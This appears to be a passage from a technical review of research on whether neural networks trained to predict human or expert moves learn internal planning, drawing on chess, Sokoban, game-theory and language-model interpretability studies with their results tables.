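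Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built a chess system called Allie. Its network reads the moves so far and gives probabilities for the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. It also predicts how long a person would think and who will win. Allie's tree search runs more trials when the predicted thinking time is longer, with an average of 50 per move.

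The search raised Allie's accuracy only from 55.7% to 55.9%, but it had more effect in play. In a trial of 7,483 online games, Allie with adaptive search matched its opponents' strength to within 49 rating points on average. Without search, it was much less evenly matched with opponents rated about 2500.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, then trained Maia-3, which predicts human moves without search. It has 79 million weights, fewer than a quarter as many as Allie. Its designers represented each square of the board as a separate unit and let the network learn which squares matter to one another in a given position, such as two squares that a rook could move between. Maia-3 also receives the seven previous positions. Monroe and colleagues tested it on the 884,049 positions that Zhang, Jacob and colleagues had used for Allie, so its score can be compared directly with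 these:

| Predictor | Search? | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | No | 57.1% |
| Allie | Yes | 55.9% |
| Allie | No | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, small version with 5 million weights | No | 55.4% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | No | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | No | 52.0% |
| Maia, with the version closest to each player's rating | No | 51.6% |

Maia-3, which has no built-in planner, beat the best earlier system that had one by 1.2 percentage points. Its lead grew with the players' ratings, and search had also helped the original Maia most with highly rated players. A better network may have learned some of what search used to add, but the scores don't establish this, because Maia-3 also had newer training data and a design better suited to the board. The table shows that a network without search can outperform an older network with it. Search might still help predict people's choices,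 because Monroe and colleagues didn't test whether adding a tree search to Maia-3 would improve its predictions.

Comparing models' scores from different test sets can mislead, because the choice of test set can change a score by more than the gap between models. Maia-2 predicted 53.25% of moves on its own test set, which contains rapid games, and 52.0% on Allie's, which contains blitz games (usually three to five minutes per player). The first figure is Tang and colleagues' average across their three rating groups. The 1.25-point difference is slightly larger than Maia-3's lead over Allie.

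### Clocks and move histories

Two people in the same position may choose differently because one has five minutes left and the other has five seconds. A player's earlier moves may also reveal a plan. The time left and the player's plan can affect which move they play, even though neither changes which move is best.

In *Otter*, Kumar S (2026) trained a network with 15.3 million weights that receives the last 20 moves and the time on the clock. To measure the effect of these inputs, the study compared three versions of the network on 1.1 million positions from rapid games, with 100,000 from each of 11 rating bands. The version that saw only the position and the ratings predicted 47.61% of moves. Adding the earlier moves raised this to 52.85%, and adding the clock raised it to 55.23%. Together, the two inputs improved accuracy by between 7.2 and 8.0 percentage points in every band. The full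 version's accuracy rose from 49.48% for players rated below 1100 to 57.38% for those between 1900 and 1999, then fell to 56.80% for those above 2000.

The first gain is probably larger than it would be for a stronger network. Maia-2 also sees only the current position and the players' ratings, and it reached 53.25% on its own test set. Kumar S compares this figure with Otter's 55.23% and attributes Otter's lead to the clock and the move history. But the test sets differ, and *Otter* acknowledges that the training data aren't matched either, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The comparison between Otter's three versions is more reliable because they were tested on the same positions.

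Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, added the clock to the Maia-3 design and compared the new model with the released Maia-3 on the same games from May 2026. On positions chosen by Maia-3's rules, which leave out fast games and moves made after either player has dropped below 30 seconds, the new model predicted 57.88% of moves and Maia-3 predicted 57.46%. On the complete set of almost 1.5 million positions, the scores were 56.79% and 55.45%. The second comparison puts Maia-3 at a disadvantage because it was not trained on the fastest games or on players short of time.

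Dziwniel and Lu also trained two smaller networks that differed almost only in whether they received the clock as input. The one with the clock did better by 0.61 points for players rated 1200 to 1500 and by 0.91 points for those rated 2100 to 2500. When players had less than 5% of their time left, the gains for these groups were 1.93 and 2.66 points. Strong players may adapt to time pressure more consistently, which would make their choices easier to learn.

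Including the clock as an input also helped the network match how often people make mistakes. In positions where players were nearly out of time, people blundered on 11.6% of moves. The network with the clock blundered on 11.4%, and the one without it on 9.5%. When Dziwniel and Lu changed only the clock input, so that it falsely showed plenty of time, the first network's rate fell to 9.0% on the same boards.

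In these comparisons, including the clock improved predictions about as much as tree search did, and more when players were short of time. A network can easily learn to use the clock once it is in the data. A hand-written planner could use it too, for example by searching less when time is short, but someone would have to work out how time pressure changes human choices.

The clock data also show that most of these predictions are about moves made with little thought. Players with more than half their time left spent an average of 4.5 seconds on a move, and those with less than 5% left spent 1.2 seconds. Taylor's stronger claims were about people who think for hours or weeks, and games that last a few minutes can't test those claims. The professional Go games are a closer test, since professionals often have hours for a game, and search raised accuracy on them by 0.7 points. Even so, that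 result is about predicting a single choice among a few hundred legal moves, and a researcher has no such list of possible next ideas.

### Predicting people in psychological experiments

Board games have fixed rules and millions of recorded positions, both of which help a network. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) covers a much more varied set of choices. Its data come from 160 psychological experiments, including gambles, memory tests and multi-step decisions, in which over 60,000 people made 10.7 million choices. Each person's session is written as plain text, with the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next.

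Marcel Binz and colleagues had already trained Centaur, a language model with 70 billion weights, on these data. It predicted new participants' choices better than the models psychologists had written for individual tasks. Oh and Gobet trained 14 smaller language models the same way. When these models predicted the choices of new participants in familiar experiments, size hardly mattered, and a model with 0.6 billion weights matched Centaur with suitable training settings.

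Oh and Gobet found that people's choices were much harder to predict in 18 experiments that weren't in the training data. Only three of the 14 models predicted them better than the best language model not trained on human choices, whereas all 14 did on familiar experiments. Among the eight models they compared most closely, the difference in log-loss between the best and the worst was 0.028 on familiar experiments and 0.244 on new ones. The larger models were clearly better on the new experiments.

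The models' good scores on familiar experiments came partly from using information about the task, not just from continuing patterns in a person's earlier choices, such as pressing the same key again. When Oh and Gobet replaced the details of what people saw and what happened afterwards with generic words, but left the choices in place, the models lost 75.7% of the improvement they had gained from training. However, what the models had learned from the task information didn't always carry over to new kinds of tasks.

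### Goals, habits and programs

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, a 2025 paper by Kunal Jha and colleagues, compares a predictor that infers goals, the kind Soares expected, with others closer to Dewey's model of thoughts and habits. Each predictor receives a short record of what a person or an AI system did in a grid world or a simulated household, and predicts the next actions.

ROTE, the new method, competed with behavioural cloning and with a method that inferred the goals and beliefs that would explain the observed actions. ROTE describes behaviour as a short computer program. A language model writes many candidate programs, and ROTE gives more weight to those that fit the observed actions. For someone who patrols a building, a program might be "walk along the wall until it ends, turn right, repeat". This program contains no goal and doesn't compare consequences, but it predicts the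 next hundred steps as easily as the next one.

ROTE predicted behaviour up to 50% more accurately than the other methods. It had a large advantage over cloning when there were few observations, because inferring a short program requires much less data than learning a policy that must cover every situation. The result supports Dewey's view for routine behaviour. But the tasks favour routines, and the method has a lot of built-in structure, including a programming language and a procedure for weighing candidate programs. It would be less suitable for predicting a person who invents a new plan when the old one fails, unless one of the programs included planning.

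### When leaving out strategic reasoning does harm

*ElementaryNet* (2025), by Greg d'Eon and colleagues, uses games in which players can rely less on habit. Two people who can't communicate each choose an action from a table of payoffs, and they play each game only once. Suppose you can choose between top and bottom. Top pays 9 if the other player chooses left and 0 if they choose right, while bottom pays 3 and 5 respectively. If the other player earns more from right whatever you do, you should expect right and choose bottom, even though top has the higher average payoff (4.5 against 4).

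Economists call the second kind of reasoning strategic. You predict what the other player will do, then choose the best response. This is a simple form of planning that looks only one step ahead.

The best earlier predictor for such games was a neural network, GameNet. Its designers meant part of it to represent people who don't reason about others, but d'Eon and colleagues showed that this part could itself reason strategically. They then designed ElementaryNet, which they proved could not. On its own, ElementaryNet predicted people's choices much less accurately than GameNet. When the researchers added a hand-written layer that computes best responses to ElementaryNet's predictions, its performance became statistically indistinguishable from GameNet's.

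People's choices in these games therefore can't be predicted well from non-strategic habits alone, which supports the first claim in Taylor's notes, that a predictor of planners needs some of their machinery. GameNet's result supports Dewey on the second claim. Even without the hand-written layer, GameNet predicted people far better than ElementaryNet did, so a sufficiently flexible network can compensate for the missing layer by learning from data. Its designers had not realised that this part of their network could reason strategically.

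## Planning found inside networks that were given no planner

Planning is hard to recognise from a network's behaviour alone, just as GameNet's predictions did not show how it had computed them. A network may push a box along a sensible route because it compared several routes, or because it learned a rule of thumb that usually gives the same answer.

### What counts as evidence

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Researchers test for this by giving the network more computation, reading future actions from its activity, and altering that activity.

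A planner can use extra time to look further ahead, whereas a lookup table returns the same entry regardless of time. If a network performs better when it runs for longer before acting, that suggests planning. But the extra time may simply let it combine information from the whole board, which takes several steps if the network passes information only between neighbouring squares.

To read future actions, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, on the network's internal activity. Let g be the list of numbers that the network holds for one square. The probe gives each possible answer k, such as "a box will leave this square to the left", a score

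score(k) = wₖ · g

and picks the answer with the highest score. Training adjusts only the probe's weights wₖ. If the probe reliably predicts actions ten steps away, the network's activity contains information about those actions.

That alone doesn't show that the network planned them. Suppose the wall in the four-square maze sometimes stands between C and D and sometimes between B and D. The wall's position determines which route is open, so a probe can predict the robot's whole route from a network that represents only that position. In that case the probe, not the network, has computed the route. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe simple and comparing it with another probe that receives only the raw input. Even if the network has computed the route, it may not use the route to choose its moves.

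Researchers can test whether a network uses a plan to choose its actions by changing the activity that represents the plan. If they change activity that represents the route through B so that it represents the route through C, the robot should go down instead of right. The new behaviour has to match the new plan, because damaging a network also changes what it does. Researchers can compare the result with the effect of random changes of the same size. The altered activity should also represent actions beyond the next move, because any network has activity just before its output that represents the next move, and altering that activity changes the move whether or not the network planned it.

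### Sokoban and a network that can play it

Most of this work uses Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player moves around a grid of walls and floor and has to push every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square behind it is free. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner is stuck for good. The standard levels have four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid whose outer squares are all walls. The player and boxes can be arranged on the remaining 64 squares in up to 38 million ways, and the walls differ from level to level.

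The recurrent network that Guez and colleagues trained on this game has three layers. Each layer holds 32 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for every square of the level. Convolutions update each square's numbers from the squares around it. The network runs its three layers three times before each move, so it performs nine layers of computation in sequence. The layers' activity carries over to the next move.

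The architecture supplies a memory laid out like the board, repeated computation, and the assumption that the same rules apply at every square. It also sends a summary of the whole board to every square, so information travels across the board faster. It doesn't supply a transition model, a way to compare routes, or the knowledge that boxes can get stuck. The network has to learn whatever it needs about these from rewards.

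The layout of the memory affected performance. After a billion training steps, the original design, which stored its memory in grids, solved 99% of new levels, while a recurrent network that stored its memory as an ordinary list of numbers solved 74%. Two designs with more built-in planning also did worse than the original. A network that predicted future states with a learned model solved 84%, and one structured like a search tree solved 57%.

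To test the effect of extra computation, Guez and colleagues made the trained network do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of each level. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. The network with the ordinary memory did not improve with the same delay.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network and found a similar gain. It solved 4.7% more levels when given six idle steps. The idle steps helped most on levels with long solutions, and they also helped on levels where an obvious early push leads to trouble. On levels that the network solved only with the idle steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

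The network had also learned to gain extra time. It sometimes walked the player in a circle without touching a box, although every step slightly reduces the reward. Adding six idle steps at the start eliminated about three quarters of the circles that would have begun in the first five steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced individual circles with equally long pauses, the player followed the same route as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. This is a very simple form of the selection that Taylor thought a system that predicts people would need.

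### Reading a plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues trained a similar network and looked inside it for two pieces of information about each square: the direction from which the player would next enter it, and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Either answer could also be "never". A single-square probe had just 160 weights.

Most squares in a level see no further action, so a probe could achieve high accuracy by always answering "never". Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct, with recall, the share of actual cases that it finds:

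F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score combines precision and recall, so 90% precision and 80% recall give a score of about 85%. Bush and colleagues averaged this score over the possible answers, so that rare answers counted as much as the common answer, "never". Probes on the network's activity scored far higher than probes on the raw input. Probes that read a 3 × 3 patch of activity scored barely higher than those that read a single square, so the network stores information about a square at the matching position in its memory.

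The probes' outputs for all the squares together form a map of the plan, with arrows from boxes to targets. In successive maps, lines of arrows grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. Sometimes the maps first showed a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. During five idle steps at the start, the maps predicted the player's later actions more and more accurately, as one would expect if the network were using the time to plan.

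To test whether the network acts on this plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. Without intervention, the network takes the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's activity along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to its activity at the start of the long one. Adding wₖ to g raises the probe's score for answer k, and the network should change its plan if it uses the same information as the probe. The intervention counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

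| Layer changed | Player takes the long route | Same, with random changes | Box takes the long route | Same, with random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes worked surprisingly often, though their success varied widely between sets of random weights. Changes based on the probe worked much more often, and they counted as successes only if the network followed the new route to the end. The plan and the benefit from idle steps also appeared at about the same stage of training. Over the first 50 million training steps, versions of the network with more readable plans gained more from idle steps.

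The 2024 experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues show why interventions are necessary. They changed the activity h by the smallest amount that would raise a probe's score to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h · p) / |p|²

Here p is the list of the probe's weights. If h = (1, 2) and p = (3, 4), the score is 11. To raise it to 16, the formula adds (3, 4) × 5/25 = (0.6, 0.8), which gives h′ = (1.6, 2.8). Several probes predicted the future well but gave almost no control over it:

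| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Interventions that worked, on average | Same, counting the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.4% | 43.7% | 77.8% |
| Direction in which the player will leave a square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the player will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target the player will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

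The network seems to plan mainly in terms of where boxes go, and the player's movements mostly follow from that. The interventions give little support for the idea that it chooses a box and then acts on that choice, though someone who had only the F1 scores would conclude this. Planning in terms of boxes may also explain why Bush and colleagues could redirect the player so easily, since the player's route in their levels was independent of the boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise gained control of the player's route in a level where the boxes did not determine it.

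Two of the failed interventions also suggest that the network keeps evaluating its plan. It did not carry out an altered plan that would have pushed a box against a wall, where the box could never reach a target. In a nearly empty level, it followed an imposed roundabout route only while the intervention continued, then switched to a more direct one. But in 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues still considered their probes very weak evidence of search, because they had found no sign that the network held several plans at once or compared their values.

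### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later traced the plan to individual channels in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 hold parts of the plan. High activity at a square in a "box right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will move right. Some of these path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover those ten to fifty steps ahead. The network can therefore plan to push one box right from a square and later push another box down from the same square.

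To check that these path channels carry the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the channels' memory of the previous step but let them respond to the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 41.3% when they did this to only 37 randomly chosen path channels, and by 10.5% when they did it to the 37 other channels, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. Changing the box channels altered the player's next action in 86.3% of attempts.

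Because the plan sits in known channels, the weights between those channels show how the network constructs it. Suppose a box stands at the left end of a corridor, on square 1, with a target on square 5. The finished plan needs "right" on squares 1 to 4. It develops as follows:

1. The first layers detect the box and the target, then mark "right" on square 1, where the box is, and on square 4, next to the target.
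2. One set of weights copies the activity a square to the right, from 1 to 2. Another copies it a square to the left, from 4 to 3. The two lines meet, and the plan is complete.
3. Negative activity at walls and targets keeps the lines from growing any further.

Working from both ends takes one round of copying here instead of three. The weights that copy "right" one square to the right encode where a box ends up after such a push, so Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as part of a learned transition model. The weights that let a line turn a corner are weaker, so the network tends to continue the line straight ahead until something blocks it.

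The same weights also remove dead ends. In one level, a line growing backwards from the target reached a junction and continued straight, then turned and ran into a wall. The wall produced strong negative activity, which the copying weights carried back along the line to the junction. As the failed route weakened there, the other branch grew until it met the line coming from the box. When the researchers forced the activity at the wall to be positive, the network's route went through the wall.

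They repeated this test on transitions from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly weakened beside a square with negative activity. Making that activity positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but 48.9% in the short-term ones. In the short-term channels, negative activity also helps the network choose between routes. Channels for different directions suppress one another at each square, so a slightly stronger route soon eliminates the others. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for this, two equally good routes both stayed active.

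Information spreads outwards from the goal, as in value iteration, but unlike a discounted value, the activity doesn't measure a route's length. The network usually chooses shorter routes only because their two ends meet sooner. In one test, the researchers set up two partly finished routes of 7 and 13 squares. The network chose the longer route when each had two squares missing, and the shorter one when the longer route had three missing.

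Four other networks, trained separately with the same design, developed the same kinds of channels and copying weights. The account doesn't yet explain 21 of the channels or how the network decides when to switch between boxes. Moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

### Is it planning or a shortcut?

What the network learned could still be a set of shortcuts that work only in Sokoban. Its performance on unfamiliar levels provides some evidence about this. It had trained only on levels with four boxes, but Guez and colleagues found that its performance dropped by just 3.5% on levels with seven. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its final layers, which fit only 10 × 10 grids, so that they could test it on larger levels. It solved 59 of 480 levels that were larger in both dimensions, one of them only after 128 idle steps. On levels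 from the same outside collections that were no larger than those used in training, it solved 180 of 482.

The network fails on large levels because activity fades as a line grows, and during training the lines never had to be very long. If each copy kept 80% of the activity, for example, only 11% would be left after ten squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would let each copy keep 96%, leaving 66% after ten squares. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the actual weights by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25 squares, whereas before it had failed on any larger than 15 × 15. Larger factors could make the activity chaotic and leave the network unable to abandon a bad route.

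This is hard to explain as a collection of memorised responses, because strengthening a memorised response wouldn't be expected to produce correct routes through mazes of a new size. The network extends possible sequences of pushes, checks them against obstacles, drops those that fail and acts on the rest, which is planning in the ordinary sense. However, it plans for only one game and, unlike a hand-written tree search, would have to train again to play a different one. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban network without recurrent connections, but they consider it an open question whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in any environment.

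AI safety researchers call such a system a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The term dates from 2019, when nobody had a clear example. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues present the Sokoban network as a concrete example.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

The Sokoban networks learned from rewards, so their training directly encouraged good planning. Dewey's argument was about predictors, and the network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, predicts a planner. Leela combines this network with Monte Carlo tree search. Its developers train the network to give each move roughly the share of trials that the search gave it, so the network learns to predict the outcome of a search without running one.

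Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the chess engine Leela's network without its search. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it plays at a rating above 2600 on Lichess with a single forward pass per move. From 900,000 puzzles, the researchers kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, because these were the most likely to need look-ahead.

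In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4 and checkmates. If Leela looks ahead, information about the rook's later move to h4 should influence its choice of the knight move. Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching:

1. They ran the network on the puzzle and recorded the probability of the correct move.
2. They ran it on a slightly altered board. The alteration changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network, so simple pattern recognition presumably missed its importance.
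3. They ran the network on the original puzzle again, but at one square in one layer they inserted the activity from the altered board.
4. They measured how far the log-odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), had fallen.

In the tenth layer, inserting activity at the destination of the *third* move (h4 in the example) lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Inserting it at the most sensitive other square, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, lowered them by only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

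In a transformer such as Leela, each square takes in information from others in proportion to a set of attention weights. Jenner and colleagues found one component that often carried information from the third move's destination to the first move's. They set the weight for that connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the log-odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Other components connected squares a knight, bishop or rook's move apart, which would help the network compute a piece's options after it had moved. A simple probe could also read the best third move from the network in 92% of puzzles where Leela found a single best line.

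These tests show that look-ahead occurs in some positions, but not how common it is. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to reveal it. In 83% of them, the first two moves ended on the same square, usually because one player sacrificed a piece and the other captured it. The effects were weaker in the rest, so the network may have a specialised mechanism for sacrifices, which would be closer to sophisticated pattern recognition than to a general search.

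Later tests extend and qualify this finding. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers more than one line of play. The network uses similar mechanisms for nearer and more distant moves, but how much it uses them varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner's tests on puzzles where the network favours the right move in its middle layers but not in its output. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. A network can therefore contain a planning computation and still choose its move on other grounds.

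Leela is evidence for both sides of the exchange between Dewey and Taylor. Its network was trained to imitate a planner and developed some look-ahead of its own, as one would expect from the first claim in Taylor's notes. But Leela's developers did not need to design or understand that look-ahead, and researchers found it only years after the program had become one of the strongest in the world.

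### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models first learn to predict the next word of text that people wrote, and some of those people planned ahead. A poet who ends a line with "grab it" may choose "rabbit" as the next rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined whether their model Claude 3.5 Haiku does something similar in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

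The researchers broke the model's activity down into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. The model then wrote a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green" instead, the line ended in "green", and the words before it changed to fit. In a test on 25 poems, inserting a new target word worked about 70% of the time.

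The changed wording in the middle of the line is the strongest evidence of planning here. A model that had only stored a list of possible rhymes could look one up at the end of the line, but that would not explain why the earlier words change to suit a particular rhyme. Still, this is planning on a small scale, in which the model picks a rhyme one line ahead and writes towards it. The experiment does not show the model trying out several complete lines and comparing the results. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that explanations of this type apply only to the prompt studied, whereas an analysis of the weights covers every input.

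Results on openly available models are mixed. Jatin Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma 2, a Google model with about two billion weights, improvised on the same poetry task, choosing the rhyming word only when it reached that point in the line. In computer programming tasks, it planned some words in advance and improvised others, even within similar problems. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen compared Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. The larger models were better at simple planning tasks, such as writing "an" because the next word would be "accountant". In rhyming verse, the models often identified a rhyme early but seldom planned far ahead.

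Two models can therefore produce equally good couplets even if only one has planned the rhyme in advance. On the sceptical reading, we would expect this on easy tasks, where planning brings little benefit. The experiments with Qwen3 suggest that larger models rely more on planning, but too few tasks were tested to show how general the ability is.

### What a predictor of weak players computes

Leela learned to predict a very strong planner. Maia-2, which predicts roughly half of people's chess moves, also has to predict poor moves. In principle, it might work out the better move and then replace it with the mistake a player of the given rating would probably make, or it might never work out the better move.

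*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines more than a million positions where Maia-2 predicts a serious mistake for weak players and the best move for strong ones. Only the rating changes between these predictions, while the board and the network's weights stay the same. The researchers trained probes to detect 172 chess concepts in the network's activity, such as whether a particular piece is under attack. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and accuracy for a typical concept varied by only about half a percentage point across the ratings. When Maia-2 predicts that a beginner will overlook an attack on the queen, its activity still contains the information that the queen is under attack.

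Jiao and colleagues then tested whether that activity was sufficient to find the better move. They froze everything except the network's final layer, which turns its activity into move probabilities, and retrained that layer to output the best move. This layer computes only weighted sums, so it can't do any look-ahead of its own. In a separate test, they left all the weights alone and amplified internal features associated with the relevant concept. The table gives the share of positions in which Maia-2 then chose the best move:

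| Rating given to Maia-2 | Unchanged | Features amplified | Final layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200 to 1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400 to 1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600 to 1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800 to 1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Amplifying randomly chosen features raised the lowest figure only to 16.3%. A final layer retrained only on activity from the highest rating reached 80.0% on the lowest ratings. Maia-2 therefore contains the information needed to find the better move in much the same form whether it is predicting a beginner's moves or an expert's.

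Jiao and colleagues trained a separate final layer for each concept, using positions in which that concept mattered. A layer trained on attacked queens may therefore have learned just to move the queen out of danger. Consistent with this, layers trained on one concept did worse than the unchanged network on positions that involved other concepts, except at the lowest ratings. The experiment shows that Maia-2 contains the information needed for a better decision, but not that it first chooses the better move and then discards it.

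The result is still relevant to the kind of predictor Soares expected. A system that only planned towards a beginner's goal would predict the beginner badly unless it also reproduced the beginner's mistakes. The planner fitted to people playing 4-in-a-row reproduces mistakes through hand-written rules that add noise and skip patterns. Maia-2 learned its own method, which uses much the same knowledge of the board for players of all ratings but changes how that knowledge affects the predicted move according to the player's rating.

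It is not known whether that shared knowledge includes planning. All 172 concepts describe the current position, and Jiao and colleagues leave multi-move plans to future work. Tests like those on Leela could show whether Maia-2 represents a strong player's third move before it predicts the first, and whether it still does so when the rating is lowered to 1100.

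## How much planning fits into one pass through a network

Leela's network and Maia-2 both produce a move in a single forward pass, so any look-ahead they do has to fit into a fixed number of layers. If Soares's objection about serial thought is right, such networks will fail when a plan needs a long chain of steps. Researchers can use chess to measure how much planning fits into one pass, because strong planners are available as both teachers and opponents.

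### Turning a planner's answers into training data

A chess program with a tree search can label positions to train a network, a method researchers call distillation. A label may be the move the search chose, its estimate of each move's value, or the share of trials each move received, but it leaves out the calculations behind that result. If a search gives 240 of its 400 trials to one move, 120 to another and 40 to a third, the network in the chess program Leela learns to output 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for those moves.

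Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a planner one network could absorb. They took about 530 million positions from ten million human games on Lichess and ran Stockfish on every legal move for 50 milliseconds. This gave 15.3 billion labels, which would have taken a single computer about 24 years. They converted Stockfish's scores into chances of winning with the formula

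chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × score))

where the score counts hundredths of a pawn. A lead of one pawn therefore becomes a 59% chance, and a lead of three pawns a 75% chance.

The largest network has 270 million weights in 16 layers. It receives a position and one legal move, and predicts which of 128 equal ranges contains the chance of winning after that move. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest predicted chance. These passes don't depend on one another, so they could run at once, and the longest chain of serial steps is one pass followed by a comparison.

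This network found the complete solution to 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers. In 174 fast games against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level there. Its rating against other programs was 2299. In a tournament between programs, the version of Stockfish that had supplied the labels was rated 412 points higher than the network, which means Stockfish would be expected to score about 91% of the points in a match between them.

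When Ruoss and colleagues trained smaller networks on 40 million examples each, those that learned values ended up at least 250 points stronger than the one that learned only Stockfish's best move. A best move leaves out how good the alternatives were, and records of people's choices usually leave this out too.

### Positions the network misjudges

Some of the network's mistakes have little to do with planning. Its input is only the current position, so it can't detect when a move will cause a draw by repeating an earlier position. It also plays indecisively when it is winning, because Ruoss and colleagues labelled every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, however many moves it took. In one game, a smaller version could have forced mate in three moves but started a mate in five. With no record of its earlier choices, such a network may switch between winning plans until the game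 is drawn. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them were clearly winning, so the Lichess ratings include a little help from search.

The tactical mistakes are better evidence about planning. Chess masters who studied the games found that most losses to other programs came from a single error that the opponent's calculation exposed. In one game, the network strongly favoured a capture that Stockfish rejected, but one move later its evaluation matched Stockfish's. We would expect this kind of error, which disappears once the position is a move further on, from a system that hasn't looked far enough ahead.

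The network's skill also depended on familiar positions. Ruoss and colleagues had their smallest network play Fischer random chess, in which the pieces move as usual but those behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. The network's rating fell from 2054 to 1539.

### Newer networks and longer combinations

Later networks are stronger and need only one pass to choose a move. Monroe and colleagues, who also trained Maia-3, trained a network for Leela with 191 million weights. In a tournament where they fixed the rating of Ruoss's largest network at 2299, the Leela network was rated 2374 when it picked its most probable move in a single pass, and 2466 when it evaluated every legal move separately. The single pass took less than a fiftieth of the calculation that Ruoss's network needed for a move.

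The absolute playing strength of these networks is uncertain. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a Leela network, using one pass per move, won all five games against a person rated above 2100. But Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" because ratings depend on the pool of opponents and none of these networks has been evaluated at the slow pace of classical tournaments. Ratings also depend on how they are measured. *CHSM8* (2026), which bases its ratings on games against Stockfish, rates Ruoss's 136-million-weight network at 2584 and the 270-million-weight one at 2505, the reverse of their order in Ruoss's own tournament.

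Puzzles with a forced checkmate give a clearer picture of how far ahead one pass reaches. Miłosz and colleagues tested the Leela network on puzzles that take between one and five moves. The network ran once per move, and a puzzle counted as solved only if every move kept the forced mate. Longer puzzles are therefore harder partly because they offer more chances to go wrong. To correct for this, suppose that after the right first move a mate in five is as hard as the average mate in four, and so on. Dividing each success rate by the previous one then gives the accuracy on the first move alone:

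| Moves to checkmate | Puzzles solved | Implied accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

A mate in five takes nine moves, counting the opponent's replies, and the network still seems to find the first move about three quarters of the time. But its accuracy falls steadily as the mate gets further away, and a tree search would solve nearly all of these puzzles.

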